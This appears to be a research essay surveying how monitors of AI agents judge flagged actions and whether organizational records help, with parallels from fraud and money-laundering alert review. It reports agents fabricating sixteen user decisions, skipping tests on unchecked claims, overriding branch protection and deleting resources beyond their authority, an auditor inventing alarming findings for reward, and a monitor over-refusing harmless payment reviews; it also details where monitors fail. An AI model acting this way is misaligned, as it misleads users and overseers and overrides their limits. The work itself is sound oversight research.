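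Many others were harder to grade because the grader saw only the transcript. Without the rest of the codebase, the researchers could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered. Agents often justified skipping tests by claiming the failures predated their work, but they seldom checked, so most of those cases stayed ambiguous. In another session, an agent repeatedly overrode the protection on the main branch, and the user kept giving it work. The user may have approved or may not have noticed. A record of what the team allowed its agents to merge could settle the question.

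Under the rubric, the grader had to treat a case as not severe when evidence was missing. This is a sensible way to avoid exaggeration in research on how often agents misbehave, but in a company's monitor, the same rule would close the flag on any table deletion where the transcript didn't show whether the table was live. A missing fact can be a reason to check another source, but the grader in the study had no other source to check.

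Its definition of severity also differs from the one a reviewer needs to choose a response. In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented all sixteen decisions and saved them as the user's own. The user noticed, and the agent's document was easy to withdraw, so the damage was slight. The grader marked the case as severe because the fabrication was flagrant. That may well be the right grade for the agent's honesty, and it is a good reason to check the agent's other sessions, but it is a poor guide to the loss in this one.

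Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse damage in only about 0.05% of sessions, while the severe evasion rate in SWE-chat is about 35 times as high. Different definitions probably explain much of this gap. Tang and colleagues counted only damage that a developer had visibly objected to, while Zhang's team also counted unreviewed code that reached live use without breaking anything. Tang and colleagues did directly measure how accurately their model judged severity, and it was the model's weakest result. This is partly because people disagree about what is serious, as Tang's experts often did.

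### Finding the fact that makes a payment legitimate

Sometimes the fact that shows whether an action is harmful is in the transcript, but far from the action it explains. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors could find such facts and connect them. They started with harmless transcripts in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. They padded these with irrelevant email and file searches, in some cases to more than 50,000 tokens. Each harmful transcript had a harmless version that was identical except for the violation.

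| Task | What the monitor has to work out | What happens in the harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Which address the user approved | The agent pays an address that differs by one letter |
| Tracking | Who holds the role the user named | The user asks the agent to pay the logistics lead, who is Jake, and it pays Olivia |
| Structuring | Which payments belong together | The agent splits a prohibited $9,500 transfer into payments of $3,100 |
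| Constraints | What the user allowed the money to be for | The user allows payments only for a resort, and the agent uses money set aside for dining |

The monitor saw the agent's actions and their results, but not its reasoning, and gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The monitor's gap is the average score of the harmful transcripts minus the average score of the harmless ones. A monitor that gives every transcript a 5 catches every violation but has a gap of zero.

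With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap between scores for harmful and harmless transcripts narrowed as the transcripts grew longer and almost vanished beyond 50,000 tokens. In some tests with more than 30,000 tokens, monitors scored harmless transcripts higher than harmful ones. Performance fell most sharply on retrieval and structuring. Performance on tracking and constraints was poor at every length, so even in a short transcript the monitor might fail to connect a role in one file with a name in a payment.

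Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to overload. When a monitor loses track of who is who, it treats behavior as suspicious by default. Some monitors also refused to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess at least 80% of the structuring transcripts at every length, apparently because it mistook a question about split payments for a request to help with money laundering.

The standard monitor prompt may also explain some of the weak results on tracking and constraints. Under that prompt, an action was suspicious only if sensitive information was shared externally or misused in some other way. Lack of explicit authorization was not enough. The monitor also had to check whether the agent had followed its instructions correctly, but it could reasonably have read the rule about suspicion as permission to overlook a payment to the wrong friend.

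Splitting the work between two models helped a great deal. The first read the whole transcript and extracted the relevant facts into a short list, called a ledger, without judging them. The second received only the ledger and gave the score. On most tasks, this kept the gap above 1.5 points even for the longest transcripts. The weakest model gained little on the complex tasks. On the structuring task, the ledger's neutral wording sometimes hid the pattern that the second model needed to detect.

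The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the split. The researchers gave the first model a separate extraction prompt for each task, specifying what kind of fact to look for, while the standard monitor had only general instructions. A company can write such specific prompts only for questions it anticipates, such as whether a deletion has a ticket.

The experiment used Claude models from the 3.5 to 4.5 generations, and newer ones can probably handle more than 50,000 tokens. But the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the same difficulty affects any plan to give monitors organizational context. Pasting a year of tickets into the prompt would give the monitor the approval it needs, but also thousands of irrelevant tickets. If longer records make monitors more suspicious of harmless actions, the monitor could perform worse than it would without the tickets. Looking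 up only the relevant ticket avoids most of that risk.

### Training on harmless cases

The tendency to see trouble everywhere comes partly from training. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to find hidden behaviors in other AI models by questioning them. The researchers had planted such a behavior in the instructions of most of these models.

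The auditor learned to exploit the first two reward schemes. It made up alarming findings when rewarded for how concerning its findings were, and stated conclusions it had not established when rewarded for correctly naming the planted behavior. The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one, which was harder to exploit.

They also had to include targets with nothing planted to keep false positives low, because training only on targets with something planted would not teach the auditor to recognize a clean one. In their best version, clean targets made up half of the training. The auditor's score for avoiding false positives stayed at 99.6 out of 100, and its overall performance matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model.

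The lesson should carry over to monitors that read transcripts, although Rosu and Wang did not test one. Their harmless targets had nothing to find, but the cases that waste a reviewer's time are often benign triggers, which involve a real deviation. Training on sessions where nothing happened would not teach a monitor to recognize benign triggers. The monitor would need examples of real deviations along with the records that explained them. Without those records, two identical deletions could carry opposite labels, and the monitor would have no way to tell them apart.

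Companies have many examples of harmless deviations. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), an article by the security vendor Intezer in The Hacker News, classifies about 73,000 security alerts triggered by AI tools and agents. It counts 94.1% as legitimate activity and 5.8% as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its permission safeguards switched off. Confirmed attacks made up 0.02%, or about 15 alerts. Developers' agents routinely read stored passwords and open network tunnels, as intruders do early in an attack.

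Intezer, a vendor that benefits when customers feel overwhelmed by alerts, classified these alerts itself. They also came from conventional security tools, so the 94.1% is not an error rate for AI monitors that read transcripts. It still suggests that agents' ordinary work sets off a lot of alarms.

### Between the flag and the verdict

A monitor's accuracy only partly determines whether somebody acts. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how AI companies check the monitoring of agents that their own staff use. Offline monitoring happens after the agent has acted, and later filters may discard a monitor's flag before it reaches a human reviewer.

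OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain harmful actions that a misaligned AI might take. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

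The missing stages could make a large difference. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of synthetic attacks, the filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 75% of what they see. Only 57% of the attacks then lead to action, but the company could truthfully publish the 95% figure. GovAI wants companies to report what share of flags reaches reviewers and what share reviewers escalate, along with how much of their agents' activity they monitor and how long detection takes. At OpenAI on June 27, the alert would have counted as a success in a flag rate, even though the people who received it investigated it correctly and let the run continue.

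GovAI's proposed metrics would measure missed attacks much better than wasted reviews. They all concern coverage, speed or what happens to synthetic attacks, and a reviewer who escalated every flag would score perfectly on the escalation rate. Testing whether reviewers can judge which deviations matter would also require realistic harmless transcripts, including some with approved deviations, and a count of how many of these transcripts were escalated.

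An outside review of Anthropic suggests that published evidence can make a company's monitoring look better than it is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess for METR the company's case that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

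Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, without testing the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it redacted nothing. Still, people who had seen more of the evidence formed a lower opinion of the monitoring, which supports GovAI's complaint that outsiders cannot judge it from what companies publish.

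### Monitors with and without organizational records

None of these studies gave one monitor the same deviations with and without the relevant records and compared its severity ratings, which would be the most direct test of whether organizational context helps. Yang and colleagues came closest. In their paired transcripts, a fact elsewhere in the record determined whether a payment was legitimate, but the monitor always had the whole record. Their results show how well the monitor used the facts it was given, but not how much it would gain from facts held in another system.

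*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) varies what an AI auditor receives and concludes that this can affect the auditor's performance. In one condition, the auditor gets tools for reading transcripts of the model under investigation. These transcripts cover behaviors such as reward hacking and giving up a correct answer when a user objects, but they contain nothing about who in an organization approved the model's work.

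The existing datasets would need added organizational context before anyone could use them for such a comparison. MALT's transcripts come from test tasks, where no colleague has approved an exception and no team owns the database. The SWE-chat sessions come from real projects, but the transcripts that Transluce graded don't include the surrounding approvals and conversations.

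## What does a monitor need to know about the organization?

The framework of Siu and colleagues, in which an action is secure only relative to its execution context, sets four conditions. If the user's objective is o, the action must meet all of them:

- Task alignment: the system permits o, and the session so far serves o.
- Action alignment: this particular action serves o.
- Source authorization: every instruction that led to the action came from an authenticated source, or the action serves o.
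- Data isolation: the permissions allow each piece of information to go where the action sends it.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares two contexts in which an agent receives the same command, to delete file 13. In the first, the file's owner asks for the deletion, and all four conditions hold. In the second, the agent finds the command in an untrusted document and obeys it. Source authorization fails because the document's author had no right to give the agent orders, and task alignment fails because the agent pursued an objective that nobody authorized.

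The exact wording of the conditions matters. Source authorization has an exception for actions that serve the user's objective, so that an agent can follow a recipe from a website when the user asks it to. But action alignment already requires every action to serve that objective, so any action that fails the source condition also fails action alignment. In one of the framework's examples, a shopping agent follows text on a recipe page about which payment card to use. The example is labeled a violation, but the formula would allow it because the purchase serves the task.

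Their later paper drops the exception, which fits the example better but leaves open whose instructions the agent should follow in practice. An agent working through a queue of tickets takes instructions from whoever writes them. Someone in the organization has to decide which ticket writers may instruct it, and the transcript won't contain that decision.

For the later paper, one researcher also wrote a plausible innocent scenario for each of the 45 attack tasks in two standard tests of agent security. For example, sending $30,000 in transfers of less than $10,000 looks like evasion, but someone making a down payment might do it to stay under a daily transfer limit. These scenarios are good evidence that a monitor cannot tell from the action alone whether it is innocent, but they don't show how often the innocent explanation is true.

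### Seven kinds of context

A monitor first needs to know what someone asked the agent to do and whether that person had the authority to ask. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on security policies for agents, gives the example of sending money, which is appropriate when the task is to issue refunds but theft when the task is to summarize an inbox. The work ticket and the company's directory of roles are usually the authoritative sources for this information. An approval becomes outdated if the plan changes after the approver signs it or if the approver moves to another job.

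A monitor can easily misjudge whether a user consented to an action, even when it can see what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that allows or blocks a coding agent's actions before they run. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Nine cases are too few to generalize from confidently, but a longer list of dangerous commands would probably not have helped with most of them.

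Authority is harder to trace when one agent hands work to another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends generally giving the second agent only a subset of the first agent's permissions. But in the second agent's transcript, the first agent's instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so every task looks authorized. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the instruction at the handoff.

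Written policies have conditions and exceptions, so a monitor needs the facts that determine how they apply. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating company agents, covers some of these facts. To check an agent that answers staff questions about benefits, a monitor would need the employee's location, role and union status. To check a finance agent, it would need the approval thresholds and the rules on who may delegate authority. Thresholds change and exceptions lapse, so a monitor that has only today's limit may flag a payment that was within the limit when the agent made it. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) avoids this by storing the policy version with each decision, along with the request and the result of every rule.

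It also matters who wrote an exception. According to Anthropic's documentation for auto mode, an exception added by a developer can override the organization's ordinary block rules, but not rules the organization has made unconditional.

To estimate the harm, a monitor needs to know how valuable the affected system is and whether anyone can undo the action. It can check the data catalog and the backup system for this information. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes grading each action by its criticality and its reversibility. The grade depends on the target as well as the command, and it can become wrong without anyone changing the target, if a backup job fails unnoticed or if another team starts producing invoices from a table called "scratch". According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*,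 a daily process at OpenAI reads the code behind important tables to determine which other tables depend on them.

A monitor also needs to know whether a system is a test system or a live one, and names are a poor guide. Until a company lists its sensitive systems, Anthropic's classifier uses rules of thumb, such as treating any host with "prod" in its name as sensitive. That rule would miss a live database without "prod" in its name. The deployment configuration is more reliable, but changing one connection setting can turn a harmless test system into a live one.

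Planned events such as maintenance, data migrations and security exercises explain a lot of strange activity. A monitor should judge 400 deletions at 2 a.m. differently if the change calendar shows a migration at that hour. Calendars become outdated when work overruns or moves to another night. Security exercises are harder to account for because the organizers may hide them from the people who would respond. An event justifies only the activity that belongs to it. For example, OpenAI's hacking test did not justify the message board.

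A monitor can easily look up the agent's earlier behavior and reviewers' past verdicts in its own case log, but it can also easily trust them too much. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make such decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so reviewers may have considered only one of 50 approvals of the same action. A past verdict also stops applying when the facts behind it change, and the monitor can detect this only if the reviewer recorded the reason for the verdict.

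Finally, the monitor needs to know who owns the affected system, so it can judge whether the user was entitled to give the order and find someone who can answer questions. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job." The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been a colleague's. Ownership registers go out of date whenever teams reorganize or people leave. OpenAI's daily process also works out who owns each table, which should be more current than a list people update by hand. However, the team that wrote the code isn't always responsible for the data.

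| Context | Question | System of record | How it goes stale | A fact that could reverse the verdict on the deleted table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and approver | Did someone with authority ask for this? | Work ticket, directory of roles | The plan or the approver's job changes | The owner had signed a ticket for this exact table |
| Policy and exceptions | Which rule applied at the time? | Versioned policy, exceptions register | The rule changes or an exception lapses | Demo data needs no ticket |
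| Value and reversibility | What did the company lose, and can anyone restore it? | Data catalog, backup system | Backups fail or new systems come to depend on the data | The table held the only copy of customers' bookings |
| Test or live | Did real work depend on it? | Deployment configuration | Someone connects a test system to live data | The demo had used the live database since last week |
| Planned events | Was this due to happen now? | Change calendar | The work moves or overruns | A rebuild of the table was due that afternoon |
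| Earlier behavior and verdicts | What did reviewers decide before, and why? | Case log | The earlier reason no longer applies | Reviewers had closed six similar flags because a script rebuilds the table |
| Owner | Whose is it, and who can confirm? | Ownership register | Teams reorganize | Another team owned the table and had not agreed |

In the deleted-table example, the request to clean up the database before Friday's demo is too vague to show whether the agent was authorized to delete the table. Anthropic's documentation makes a similar distinction: asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The missing ticket counts against the agent, but reviewers closed the flags on its six earlier deletions. A monitor that looked no further would probably close the seventh flag too.

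The deployment configuration then shows that someone connected the demo to the live database last week. Reviewers had closed the six earlier flags because a script could rebuild the table. That reason no longer holds, because the script only creates invented customers and could not restore real ones. A nightly backup would limit the loss, and the ownership register would show who to call.

The monitor also has to look up the configuration as it was when the deletion happened. If an engineer noticed the mistake and disconnected the live database an hour later, the current configuration would show a harmless test system.

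### Tickets compared with chat

Structured records are easy for software to check because it doesn't have to interpret a conversation. An approval in a ticket system has an author, a time and a status, and a monitor can compare each of these with what the agent did. In an example from *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), a company policy may require a person to approve a proposed fix. An auditing agent later uses a record of people's roles and the exact version of the policy to check whether someone recorded the approval before another agent carried out the fix.

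A valid approval may not establish exactly what was authorized. An owner may sign a ticket titled "customer table cleanup" without specifying which of four customer tables they meant. People also fill in tickets after the work is done, or copy the text from last month's.

Workplace chat holds much of what tickets leave out, including informal approvals, changed plans and the reasons for both. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions about the company's data. It can search Slack and shared documents for facts about launches, outages and internal code names that the databases lack. When an employee asked why use of one product feature had dropped in December, the agent explained that a logging fault had been undercounting it since mid-November. A monitor with access only to the usage figures would have reported the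 drop as real.

The same informality makes chat poor evidence. In *Your team approved it in Slack. The code shipped something else*, Caldera imagines a message confirming that only administrators may export user data. Three people react with a thumbs-up, but the developer who builds the export feature never sees the thread or forgets it. A thumbs-up can mean "I approve this as the owner", "I agree" or "I've read it". A message such as "go ahead with the old one" may depend on a phone call that left no record, and a later message in another channel may have canceled it.

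Sometimes, though, the information a monitor needs is recorded only in chat. During an outage at 3 a.m., a database's owner may tell an engineer in chat to drop a table that is blocking the recovery, and write the ticket the next morning or never. A sales team may borrow a test server for a customer demonstration and mention it only in its own channel. An engineer who connected the demo to the live database by hand may have left no record of it except a message to a colleague.

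The most dangerous case is probably a withdrawn approval. For example, the owner might approve a ticket on Monday and write "hold off, we still need this" in chat on Wednesday, but nobody updates the ticket. A monitor that reads only structured records will find a valid approval from the right person and clear the flag with confidence. Nobody seems to have measured how often such information appears only in chat, and the frequency surely varies a lot between a bank and a ten-person startup.

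Wherever the approval is, the monitor should look for it where the approver left it. The agent's account of what the user approved is not enough, as the sixteen invented decisions in Zhang's study show. (Forged approvals elsewhere in the organization's records are a further problem.)

### When more context makes a monitor worse

Long records can overwhelm a monitor, as the experiments with padded transcripts showed. Anthropic found a related effect when testing its classifier, which normally gets the user's messages and the agent's actions. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at judging actions that went too far. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to make its actions look good.

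A version of the classifier that saw only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. If an agent cancels job "abc123", even the chosen version can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search result or made it up. The best choice of what to show the classifier depended more on who had written the material than on how much of it there was.

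Records also contradict one another. *Context Kubernetes* (2026), a design for supplying company knowledge to agents, includes a component that labels each item fresh, stale, expired or conflicted. A monitor can learn from the "conflicted" label that two records disagree, but not which one is right. The newest is often a good guess, but a casual message should not outrank a signed policy just because it arrived later. Facts can also change during a session. The Australian Government's technical standard for agentic AI includes changes in constraints and authorizations among the things agencies may need to monitor.

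The number of lookups required limits how much context a monitor can check. Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions of 200 actions each, and a full check means one lookup for each of the seven kinds of context. Checking every action would take 140 million lookups, compared with fewer than 15,000 for checking only the 2,093 flags from the earlier example.

Wider access doesn't help a monitor when the knowledge was never written down, as with the undocumented scanner at the supercomputing facility. Incomplete documentation also makes a missing record hard to interpret. If staff file tickets for 98% of approved deletions, and unapproved deletions never have one, a missing ticket multiplies the odds that nobody approved the deletion by 50. If they file tickets for only 60%, it multiplies the odds by 2.5. A monitor therefore needs to know how consistently a team files tickets to judge how strongly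 a missing one suggests an unapproved deletion.

### Broad access and narrow access

OpenAI's experience with code review is the best published argument for broad access. OpenAI trained a model to review proposed code changes and gave it tools to search the whole codebase and run the code. With this access, the reviewer found more of the real problems, and a larger share of its reports were correct. The added context therefore helped it catch problems it would have missed, as well as clear false flags, which is the benefit people usually expect.

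In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue for limiting access to context. They accept that a system would ideally judge actions with the full context, but attackers can write some of it. In their design, a language model sees only the user's request and information the developer trusts, which might include file names and email addresses but not the contents of emails. The model writes a policy for that one task, and ordinary software checks each action against it.

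The researchers tested this on 20 office tasks and planted an email asking for messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded to another address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. With the policy, it could forward them only in the task that told it to carry out the requests in urgent emails. The agent completed an average of 12 of the 20 tasks with the policy, compared with 14 without one. The system was a small prototype, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves.

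Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their design struggles with requests such as "do whatever my manager's email asks," because the policy writer cannot see the email, which contains the deciding facts. Company chat poses the same problem because the useful approvals are in messages that many people can write.

Anthropic's classifier is close to the narrow position. It is also widely used, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that it would be on by default for several subscription plans. OpenAI does something similar when a monitor approves actions rather than reviewing code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate agent that approves actions crossing the sandbox boundary in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this agent receives the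 planned action and recent context, and it can approve even a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorization.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's code reviewer could check the extra context by running the code. Anthropic's extra context included the agent's explanations of its own behavior, which the classifier couldn't check. This suggests that a monitor would gain more from access to the backup system than from another thousand chat messages, though neither company tested organizational records.

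A monitor can also have more material available to search than it actually reads. The data agent that Xu and colleagues describe can search 70,000 datasets as well as chat and documents, but it retrieves only the most relevant material for each question. It also uses the permissions of the employee who asks, which limits what it can reveal. That limit is harder to apply to a monitor. A monitor with the permissions of the agent's user might never see another team's objection to a deletion, while one with broad permissions of its own could read almost everyone's messages.

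A monitor that looks up organizational context only after raising a flag has less to read, but it can miss violations that look routine without that context. Suppose an agent deletes year-old logs as part of a regular cleanup, a week after the company's lawyers ordered staff to keep them. The transcript looks routine, so the monitor raises no flag and never looks up the order. To catch the deletion, the monitor would need to know about the order before it read the session.

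A small set of standing facts could cover many such cases, and the monitor could request anything else it needs. Anthropic's configuration for auto mode already works somewhat like this, letting a company describe its trusted services, production systems and sensitive data in plain language, as it would for a new engineer. Anthropic suggests starting with the company's code repositories and main internal services, which resolves the most common mistaken blocks, and treating repeated blocks of the same destination as a sign that the classifier lacks context. This method finds missing facts that make the classifier too strict, but a missing fact that makes it too lenient produces no block, so someone has to think of the lawyers' order and add it.

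## What do fraud detection and computer security show about adding context to alerts?

Banks and security teams have been adding context to alerts for decades. In card fraud, researchers have tested the same type of detector on the same cases with and without background records, a comparison that is missing for AI monitors. The background records helped a great deal. However, banks often don't find out which alerts were right, so most figures in this field are less certain than they look.

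### From a payment to a label

When someone pays by card online, a statistical model scores the payment for its risk of fraud. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online retailer whose model gives each order a score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically accepts orders that score below 500 (82% of them) and refuses those above 617 (3%). Human analysts review the orders in between, plus some that match the retailer's own rules.

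An analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's location and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can accept the order, refuse it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who does more research or contacts the customer. Escalating is much more likely to produce the right answer but takes far more time.

The retailer learns that an accepted order was fraudulent when the card's real owner notices the charge and disputes it, which can take weeks. Until then, a model trained on last week's orders will treat the order as legitimate. A refused order never leads to a dispute, because no money moved, so the retailer may still believe it stopped a fraud even if the customer was honest. Fraud labels therefore arrive late and are most reliable for orders that somebody disputed or investigated. If a model always refuses a certain kind of order, the retailer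 may never get evidence that most of those customers were honest.

AI monitors have the same problem. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, the monitor flagged 95 of the 100 serious ones. If reviewers read only flagged sessions, the case log will include those 95 but not the other five, so the monitor will seem to have missed nothing. Reviewers could also read a random sample of the unflagged sessions, but a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including one of the five missed cases. If they found no serious cases in it, they could be fairly confident only that less than 0.3% of unflagged sessions were serious, which could still mean almost 300 missed cases.

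### What a card's history adds

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of context in fraud detection. It used data from the Spanish bank BBVA on about 900 million transactions from 7 million cards over roughly three years. Fraud reports covered about 123,000 uses of a card number, or one transaction in 7,400. The reports did not include transaction numbers, so the researchers matched them to payments by card, date and amount, and found matches for about 112,000.

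They used software that builds features (the inputs to a model) by combining simple operations. One operation extracts the hour from the time of a payment, and another averages a quantity over the card's earlier payments. Combined, they give the cardholder's average payment hour, so a 3 a.m. payment stands out on a card normally used around lunchtime. Other features count the merchants and countries where the cardholder has paid, or measure the usual gap between payments. Each feature uses only payments made before the one being scored.

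The researchers trained one model on 236 features, including the card's history, and another on the 93 that describe only the payment itself. Both were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The test set contained 1.85 million payments.

| System | False positives | Missed frauds | Estimated cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €444,560 |
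| Payment only, set to catch 89% of frauds | 162,302 | 5,061 | €915,129 |
| With history, set to catch 89% of frauds | 53,592 | 5,247 | €678,283 |
| Payment only, weighted by amount | 214,705 | 4,607 | €877,447 |
| With history, weighted by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,066 |

With both models set to catch at least 89% of frauds, adding the card's history cut false positives by two thirds. But the bank would still have lost more money than with its existing system, because the frauds the new model missed were large. The researchers then multiplied each payment's fraud probability by its amount before deciding what to flag. False positives more than doubled, and the number of missed frauds fell by only about 500. But the total cost dropped by more than 60%, because the frauds it still missed were small. The paper's headline result, 54% fewer false positives than BBVA's system and a saving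 of €190,000, comes from this second version.

In the rule for when a review is worthwhile, the history improved the estimate of p, the probability that a payment was fraudulent, and the amount supplied L, the loss at stake. An AI monitor could repeat the first version's mistake if it used context only to judge whether someone had approved a deletion. It might clear many harmless flags but miss the few most damaging deletions.

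The comparison between the two random forests is better evidence about context than the comparison with BBVA's system, which may have differed in other ways. But both forests probably performed better in the test than they would in daily use, because every payment in the test came from a card with at least one fraud. About 2.3% of those payments were fraudulent, far above the bank's overall rate. The best version wrongly flagged about 7% of the honest ones. At that rate across all of BBVA's payments, only about one flag in 600 would be correct. The real share of correct flags would probably be higher, since honest payments on a card that a thief is also using may look stranger than most, but the researchers did not measure it. They also estimated that a false positive cost the bank about €1.40 on average, counting its lost fees but not the merchant's lost sale.

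Old history was almost as useful as new. When the researchers updated the features every 35 days, the share of correct flags in the weighted version did not fall, although the saving shrank to €123,000. This suggests that slow-moving context, such as an agent's usual workload, can be somewhat out of date and still help. It is weak evidence about approvals, which an owner can withdraw in a minute.

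### Faster decisions or better ones?

Extra information may help a person less than it helps a model. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three professional fraud analysts real orders that were hard for the retailer's model to classify. The analysts first saw only the order details, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score as well. Each explanation listed the six details that most raised or lowered the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, giving each analyst different orders.

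| What the analyst saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 49% |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 49% |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 | 38–41% |

The score made the analysts faster both times, but it lowered their accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022. The difference in fraud rates could explain this. Half of the orders were fraudulent in 2021, whereas the researchers kept the real rate of 15% in 2022. Analysts who expect fraud to be fairly rare will accept most orders, so they will do badly when half are fraudulent. The 2021 drop in accuracy could also be chance, since there were only 200 orders in each condition.

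Accuracy in every condition of the experiment, even the better accuracy in 2022, was below the 85% an analyst would have reached by accepting every order, since 15% of orders were fraudulent. The researchers therefore also measured how much revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions, with a missed fraud costing three times the value of the order. By that measure, accepting every order would probably have been worse than using the analysts, but the score brought no significant improvement. It helped analysts clear honest orders but barely helped them catch frauds.

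About 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order came from fewer escalations to a senior analyst. The score cut escalations from 5.9% of orders to 2.2%, and the researchers counted each one as ten extra minutes. They also assumed that the senior analyst was always right, so an organization that values speed could be giving up its most accurate check without noticing.

Explanations slowed the analysts down compared with the score alone and did not improve their decisions. The analysts did about as well when the explanations were built from random or irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. But genuine explanations made them feel more confident, and they were sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 24% with the score alone.

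Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model used the same signals as the analysts, so its score gave them little new information. As noted earlier, a second check is most useful when it draws on different information. In interviews, the analysts asked for something closer to organizational context, such as how the highlighted details compared with the company's past decisions, but the experiments did not test this. The experiments also cannot settle how much context helps people in general, because they involved only three analysts, who went through the stages in a fixed order.

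### Money laundering and the trouble with counting reports

A bank seldom learns whether a money laundering alert was right, because both parties to the payment may be happy with it and have no reason to complain, unlike a victim of card fraud. The bank's software flags some activity, an investigator compares it with what the bank knows about the customer, and the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the government.

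The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large US banks, covers more of what happens after an alert than most official statistics do. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank among those that kept track, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports. If that rate held across all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up. That figure probably underestimates the share of alerts that were useful, because the institute lobbies for banks that want lighter reporting duties, and police may use a report without contacting the bank.

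More recent government figures show that how useful these reports appear depends heavily on how "useful" is defined. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects them, received 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The tax agency's criminal unit opened 11.7% of its investigations because of reports of suspicious activity, large cash payments and the like. But in 88.6% of the cases it opened, the main subject had at least one such report about them.

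Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critical article from the Cato Institute, argues that the reports mostly help after investigators already suspect someone. Anthony estimates that the unit opened about 2,600 investigations, which would mean that roughly 300 began with a report. That is a fair measure of how often reports alert one agency to new crimes, but it leaves out the FBI, for which FinCEN gives no comparable figure, and the value of having a suspect's records on file.

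A filed report is weak evidence that the alert behind it mattered, partly because banks have good reason to file when in doubt. Court (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, told a congressional subcommittee that banks face penalties for failing to file reports and must report a transaction if they cannot identify a lawful purpose for it. A bank may therefore file because it lacks context. Bank examiners are not allowed to know how investigators use the reports, so they cannot easily reward a bank for filing fewer, better ones. Court was speaking for the Bank Policy Institute, but the incentive is clear from the rules themselves.

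The number of reports also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to crime. The *2025 Annual review* (2026) from FIU-the Netherlands, the Dutch unit that analyzes such reports, lists 10,771 transactions reported by card companies in 2023 and more than 420,000 in 2024. The increase came after the central bank told the companies to report all forms of fraud, including past cases. In 2025 the number fell to about 191,000. Some institutions also bundle 100 transactions into one report, while others file 100 reports for the same number.

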